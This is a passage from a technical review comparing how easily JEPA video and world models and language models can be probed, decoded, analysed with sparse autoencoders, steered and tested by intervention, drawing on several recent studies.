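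None of these tests examines the structure of NextLat's learned representations, which Teoh and colleagues say they didn't study. Their results support adding latent prediction to token prediction, but can't show which objective, used alone, would make a model easier to interpret.

### Intuitive physics from video

The strongest results in favour of latent prediction come from video. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested models on pairs of videos that differed in one physically impossible event. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. V-JEPA, a JEPA for video, predicted the representations of later frames, and the researchers measured its error. They counted the video with the larger error, or "surprise", as V-JEPA's choice of the impossible one.

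V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. V-JEPA was good at detecting that objects had vanished, but a smaller version was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting wrong collisions or changes of colour.

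The comparison with language models doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because those models were much larger and learned mainly from text. They also had to answer a written question about which video was impossible, because their text output gives no comparable measure of surprise. The language models date from 2024, so their scores don't describe current models.

The comparison with VideoMAEv2 is closer, since both models fill in missing parts of videos and Garrido and colleagues measured surprise in both. But the models were trained on different data, which can greatly affect performance. When V-JEPA was trained only on short clips of people handling objects, one of its three video collections, it performed almost at chance. When it was trained on tutorial videos, it did well even with only 128 hours of distinct footage. Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success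 to predicting in representation space. To isolate that effect, they would need a pixel predictor with the same architecture and training videos.

Surprise is also measured from a model's predictions, which may not reflect its internal variables. If a hidden ball fails to reappear, only a few pixels are affected, so a pixel predictor's error may hardly rise even if its internal layers track the ball. V-JEPA's high score shows that its predictions depend on the hidden ball, but not that any direction in its representation represents the ball's position. Fitting the same kind of linear probe for that position to both models while the ball is out of sight would test this more directly.

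## Which kind of model is easier to audit and steer today?

Language models are currently easier to audit and steer than JEPAs. Google runs probes on a deployed language model, researchers have compared steering methods on hundreds of concepts, and anyone can check an edit by reading the model's output. Comparable work on JEPAs is limited to a few studies of frozen encoders and small robot simulations. Language models have part of this advantage because only they produce text. Much of the rest may just reflect how many more people study language models, so it is weak evidence about the training objectives.

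### Probes on Gemini and on V-JEPA 2

A probe is a small classifier that reads representations the model already computes, so running one takes little extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending only the prompts the probe was uncertain about, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the error further, though the error bars are wide. Google used the findings when it deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

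Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 5 and each harmless one −1, then averages the scores. A prompt with ten harmful tokens averages 2 if it is 20 tokens long, but −0.99 if it is 10,000 tokens long. Kramár and colleagues did better by taking the highest score, or the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Their probes still offered little protection against attackers who keep rewriting a prompt until it gets through. The best probes also pass each representation through a small neural network before scoring it, so their accuracy doesn't show that Gemini represents harmfulness as a single direction.

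In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to every layer of V-JEPA 2, a latent-prediction model and the larger successor of V-JEPA. One set of probes classified IntPhys videos as possible or impossible. Their accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder, and declined again towards the output. Another set, fitted on 392 simulated videos of a moving ball, could decode the ball's speed from the earliest layers but its direction only from about a third of the way through.

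The largest version of VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, showed a similar jump, so latent prediction can't be the only cause. Smaller versions showed no reliable jump, but their size, data or objective could each explain that.

Physical information in V-JEPA 2 is easiest to read from the middle layers and becomes harder to read towards the output. This matters to an auditor because the main identifiability theorems don't cover the middle layers.

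In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) probed their small JEPA for robot control on the block-pushing task PushT. They compared it with PLDM, another JEPA, and with DINO-WM, which uses the frozen DINOv2 encoder from the related DINO family. The table gives the correlation between the true values and a linear probe's predictions, followed by the correlation for a small neural network probe.

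| Variable | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM (related family) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0.974, 0.998 | 0.955, 0.993 | 0.977, 0.999 |
| Block's position | 0.986, 0.999 | 0.938, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.999 |
| Block's angle | 0.902, 0.990 | 0.745, 0.972 | 0.979, 0.995 |

All three representations contain nearly all the information, but not always in linear form. In LeWorldModel, a linear probe explains about 81% of the variance in the block's angle and a neural-network probe explains about 98%, based on squared correlations. Angles wrap around, which alone can lower a linear score, and LeWorldModel's Gaussian target suits positions better than angles. DINO-WM scores higher, but it uses DINOv2, which was trained on about 124 million images, and keeps roughly 200 times as many tokens per frame, so its scores don't show that its training objective is better.

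### Translating a representation into words

A probe finds only what its labels describe. To look for something unexpected, an auditor needs a way to translate a representation into words, and a language model already has one, called the unembedding. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, each layer adds to a running vector for each token, and the unembedding turns the final vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the unembedding to the vector at an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there.

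In the first of the two models that predicted "left", "right" and "floor", the final representation (2, 1) gave "left" a probability of 0.67. Suppose a middle layer stores these numbers in the opposite order, (1, 2). The logit lens then wrongly gives "right" a probability of 0.67. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a matrix and an offset for each layer so that applying them to the layer's vector gives the same word probabilities as the final layer. Here it would learn to swap the two numbers back.

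Both lenses show only which next tokens a state favors, so they can miss information the model stores for later, such as the warning lamp's colour.

A JEPA has no unembedding and no decoder. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that this rules out the visual check possible with generative models, and calls the difficulty of interpreting JEPAs "a structural consequence" of their design. As a substitute, researchers can train a decoder afterwards, as Maes and colleagues did to redraw the scene from LeWorldModel's 192 numbers. It recovered the overall layout, but finer details such as the gripper's angle were partly lost in images decoded from predicted states in a robot-arm task. Such images can also mislead, because the decoder learns what scenes usually look like. If a knife lay to the right of the cup in every training image, the decoder can draw one there even though the encoder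 left it out.

Another substitute is to reuse the word labels already attached to a language model's features. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected frozen image encoders to a frozen language model through a trained matrix. They added a penalty that encourages the matrix to translate image vectors into ones that the language model's existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct. The labels on the SAE's features can then be applied to patches of an image.

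To check the labels, Kravets and colleagues took features named after an object in the picture and tested whether the most strongly activated patch lay inside the box drawn around that object. It did in 70% of cases for I-JEPA (a JEPA for still images), 93% for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP (which learns from captions). They suggest that predicting hidden regions makes I-JEPA's patches blend with their neighbours. But the encoders were also trained on different data, so comparing their scores doesn't test that explanation.

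### Sparse autoencoders on both families

An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, but someone must still work out what each direction stands for. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took 500 concepts for each task from the labels of existing SAE features and used another language model to write texts with and without each concept. The detection test included hard cases, in which a related word appears in a different sense. Simple supervised methods did best, and SAEs weren't competitive. One of these supervised methods subtracts the average representation of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

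That test evaluates the label as well as the feature. If an SAE has a good feature for a concept but a different feature has the label, the SAE fails. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, avoided the labelling problem by training a classifier on all of an SAE's features at once. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 94.6% with SAE features and 95.6% with the original representation. The SAE lost a little information, so its advantage, if any, must be that it makes the remaining information easier for a person to inspect.

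In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on V-JEPA 2. The data were 5,000 eight-second clips from head-mounted cameras. In half of the clips, an object changed, for example in shape or texture. A linear classifier on the SAE features separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.702 for the original representation. AUROC is the chance that a random clip with a change scores higher than a random clip without one.

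This is the opposite of the result for Gemma, but the comparison is uneven. The SAE version gave the classifier 16 times as many inputs, the two classifiers used different training procedures, and the evaluation used a single split of the data. The SAE also reconstructed only 71% of the representation's variance.

To name the features, Tjitrahardja watched five clips for each of the ten that rose most around the moment of change, and described five of the ten features, such as one for a hand repositioning an object it holds. These descriptions are less reliable than they sound, because each clip had to show a change with the feature peaking close to it. People usually change objects with their hands, so such clips would often show hands acting on objects whatever the feature represents. A stricter check would mix in clips for randomly chosen features and not tell the reviewer which were which.

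In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automated such a check for three image encoders, including DINOv2 but no JEPA. A language model reads captions of image patches and a feature's activations on them, then proposes a concept. A language model then uses that concept to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, and they validated it in a user study. The usual measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, didn't correlate with this score or with one another. An SAE that does well on those measures may therefore have features that people can't understand.

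### More features than coordinates

One possible reason for the weak SAE results is superposition, in which a representation stores more features than it has coordinates. This can work if only a few features are active at a time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that under superposition, features may be linearly represented without being linearly accessible, meaning that the representation is a weighted sum of the features but no weighted sum of its coordinates recovers a feature.

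Suppose a representation with two coordinates stores three features, each with a strength between 0 and 1, by adding multiples of these vectors:

- hand: (1, 0)
- cup: (0, 1)
- knife: (−1, −1)

Each scene contains at most two of the three objects. In the training scenes, the hand appears with the cup and the cup with the knife, but the hand never appears with the knife. The first coordinate therefore detects the hand perfectly in training, because it equals the hand's strength in scenes with a hand and never exceeds zero in the others. If a hand of strength 0.9 then appears with a knife of strength 0.6, the representation is (0.3, −0.6), and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 on the first coordinate misses the hand.

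The information is still there, because only the right combination of at most two features produces (0.3, −0.6). A decoder has to search through combinations to find it, and no linear classifier can replace that search for all three pairs.

Superposition also violates an assumption behind LeJEPA's guarantee, ordinary ICA and DSReg, which all need as many coordinates as latent variables so that the map h has an inverse. In the example, adding the same amount to hand, cup and knife leaves the representation unchanged, so h has no inverse unless we know the features are sparse. LeJEPA's theorem rules out sparsity because it assumes Gaussian variables, which are practically never zero. The theorem about language models with equal predictions still holds, since it compares two representations and doesn't involve latent variables. Both language models may hold the same features in superposition.

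The number of coordinates a representation needs depends on how we read features from it. If k of n features are active at once, a search needs on the order of k log(n/k) coordinates, and a linear readout needs about (k²/log k) log(n/k). For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate about 920 coordinates for a search and 20,000 for a linear readout. They compare these figures with a typical transformer's 4,096 coordinates. The V-JEPA 2 encoder in Tjitrahardja's study has 1,024. The formulas leave out unknown constants, and their results depend heavily on k. With ten features active, they give about 115 and 500. We don't know k for real models of either kind.

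Simulations with 50 to 10,000 features tested each method on combinations of features that were absent from training. FISTA searches for the sparsest good reconstruction of each input separately. With the true dictionary, it detected a chosen feature in the new combinations with about 97% accuracy, whatever the number of features. When it also had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, against 83% for a linear probe, but fell behind the probe at larger sizes. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

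An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder, which makes only one pass, picks the wrong entries. To find out which was the main problem, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm. Recovery hardly improved, so the main problem was the dictionary.

The evidence from real models doesn't fully support the title's advice to stop probing. On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA with a learned dictionary scored 95.8%, 0.2 points above the linear probe. That test included no new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations. A developer could build such a benchmark more easily for video, by filming or simulating a hand with a cup and a cup with a knife, then testing the encoder on a hand with a knife.

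### Steering by prompt, by vector and by goal

The usual way to steer a language model is to add a multiple of a concept's vector to the model's representation while it writes. In AxBench, a language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so gibberish that contains the concept scores zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored highest, and fine-tuning came second. Of the methods that edit representations, only one, which learns its vector from labelled examples, came close. SAEs did worse.

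So the most effective way to steer a language model in this benchmark is to prompt it, not to edit its internal variables. An overseer may still want to edit them, because a user can try to override the overseer's prompt with another.

Joseph and colleagues tried to change how V-JEPA 2 represents a ball's direction of motion. They trained a linear probe for direction, removed the part of the representation it used, trained another probe on the remainder, and repeated the process. They then edited the representations of new videos so that all these probes gave 90 degrees, and measured the result with a separate probe trained on other data. Before the edit, this probe's output differed from 90 degrees by 82.9 degrees on average, because the balls were moving in eight different directions. Editing with one to five probes left the error above 50 degrees, and editing with 20 reduced it to 11.9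 degrees.

Each probe has two outputs, for sine and cosine, so 20 probes cover about 40 of the encoder's 1,024 dimensions. Joseph and colleagues contrast this with language models, where a single vector can often control even complex behaviour such as refusing a request. But the two experiments measure different things. A steering vector in a language model only has to change the text, and can leave other copies of the concept in place. In the video experiment, the edit had to change the output of an independent probe, which could use any remaining copies. The experiment shows that direction is spread over many dimensions. It does not yet show that anyone can steer the model by editing direction, because nobody checked whether V-JEPA 2's own predictions changed.

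Kravets and colleagues measured behaviour, but only that of a language model. They edited the translated image vectors at an object's location to remove the object or replace it with another, and a second language model judged the first model's new description. The table shows full successes, partial successes and failures for 100 images per cell. A partial success changed the object but introduced details that weren't in the picture.

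| Encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 8, 25, 67 | 17, 47, 36 |
| I-JEPA, without the SAE penalty | 8, 18, 74 | 20, 9, 71 |
| DINOv2 (related family) | 47, 49, 4 | 59, 28, 13 |

The penalty cut I-JEPA's failures at replacement by about half but made little difference to removal. All the edits took place inside the language model, after I-JEPA had produced its features, so they show how well a language model can use those features once they are translated. They don't test any variable I-JEPA uses for its own predictions.

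People can steer a JEPA built for control by changing its goal, much as they steer a language model by changing its prompt. In LeWorldModel, the goal is a picture of the scene the robot should produce. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) adds a small network that lets people state the goal as a sentence. When the sentences described a push stage by stage, the agent completed the push as often as it did with goal pictures.

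Planning also lets an auditor check a representation without relying on words. If the representation places the cup to the left of where it is, the gripper misses it. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel's success rate in PushT was 18% higher than PLDM's. But LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM in the simpler Two-Room task, perhaps because a Gaussian with many dimensions fits such a simple world poorly. Wu, Zeng and colleagues' experiment with simulator errors showed that success is a coarse test, and an auditor can't tell from a failed plan which variable was wrong.

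### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, such as the count of coin tosses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes interventions as one of the most direct ways to distinguish such correlates from features with causal influence.

For the robot's warning lamp, the test could go as follows.

1. Take two scenes that differ only in the lamp, red in one and green in the other.
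2. In the representation of the red scene, replace the component that encodes the lamp with the one from the green scene, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the rest of the model.
4. Check whether the output moves towards the output for the green scene, and whether a random edit of the same size does less.

In a language model, the probability of "stopped" should fall and the probability of "moved" should rise. In a JEPA, the predicted next representation should move towards the encoder's representation of the arm coming down, so the test works without a decoder. The component has to be simple, such as a few linear directions, because an arbitrary invertible map can make almost any network pass the test, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

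An edit may also leave the output unchanged even though the model uses the lamp's colour, if the model stores the colour twice and the edit changes only one copy. The many probes for direction in V-JEPA 2 suggest this is a real risk in video encoders.

Joseph and colleagues also intervened on the encoder around the layers where direction becomes readable. They stopped each patch from receiving information from its neighbours in space or time, then fitted probes again.

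| Blocked information | Direction, R² | Impossible videos, accuracy | Object class in photographs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| From nearby times | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| From nearby places and times | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The intervention shows that V-JEPA 2 needs this local exchange of information to compute both kinds of physics, but hardly needs it to recognise objects. In the second row, the encoder can no longer distinguish impossible videos from possible ones, although the direction of motion is still easy to read. This fits another of the paper's findings, that the encoder's directions for the two tasks overlap no more than random ones would. Being able to read the direction of motion therefore doesn't prove that the encoder uses it to distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

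JEPAs for control provide a second example of the gap. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* studies scenes where actions change only a small part of the image, which leads the encoder to discard the moving objects. Adding a loss for inferring the action, as in *Sensorimotor World Models*, fixed this problem in small encoders. In larger encoders, probes could read the variables again, but planning had not yet recovered.

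*JEPA-Anything* (2026) applies the intervention test to planning by dividing the predicted state into four perpendicular parts and intervening on each to see whether predictions and plans depend on it. The divided model earned a higher average reward than an ordinary JEPA of equal capacity in two simulated walking tasks and a lower one in a third, so the division has no clear benefit for control.

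An auditor can also test a model by altering its input. Maes and colleagues edited videos so that an object either jumped to a random place or suddenly changed colour, then measured LeWorldModel's prediction error. The jump raised the error significantly in all three environments, but the colour change didn't. That result is a warning sign for a robot that has to notice when a lamp turns red. The test required neither labels nor a decoder.

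### Tests that JEPAs still lack

None of these studies offers a JEPA equivalent of AxBench, which compares several methods on hundreds of concepts and scores them by what the model does. Text examples of concepts such as politeness already exist, but someone has to film or simulate a hidden ball or a sliding cup. Simulators do have an advantage for physical variables, because they can supply the exact scene that an edit should imitate.

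No one has tested the SAE features of V-JEPA 2 by intervening on them, and Tjitrahardja lists such a test among the next steps. An edit for the direction of motion already exists. A researcher could pass the edited representation through the remaining layers and into V-JEPA 2's predictor, then compare the result with the representation of a ball that actually moves at 90 degrees. Repeating this on VideoMAEv2 with the same videos would begin to show whether steering is difficult because of latent prediction or because of video.
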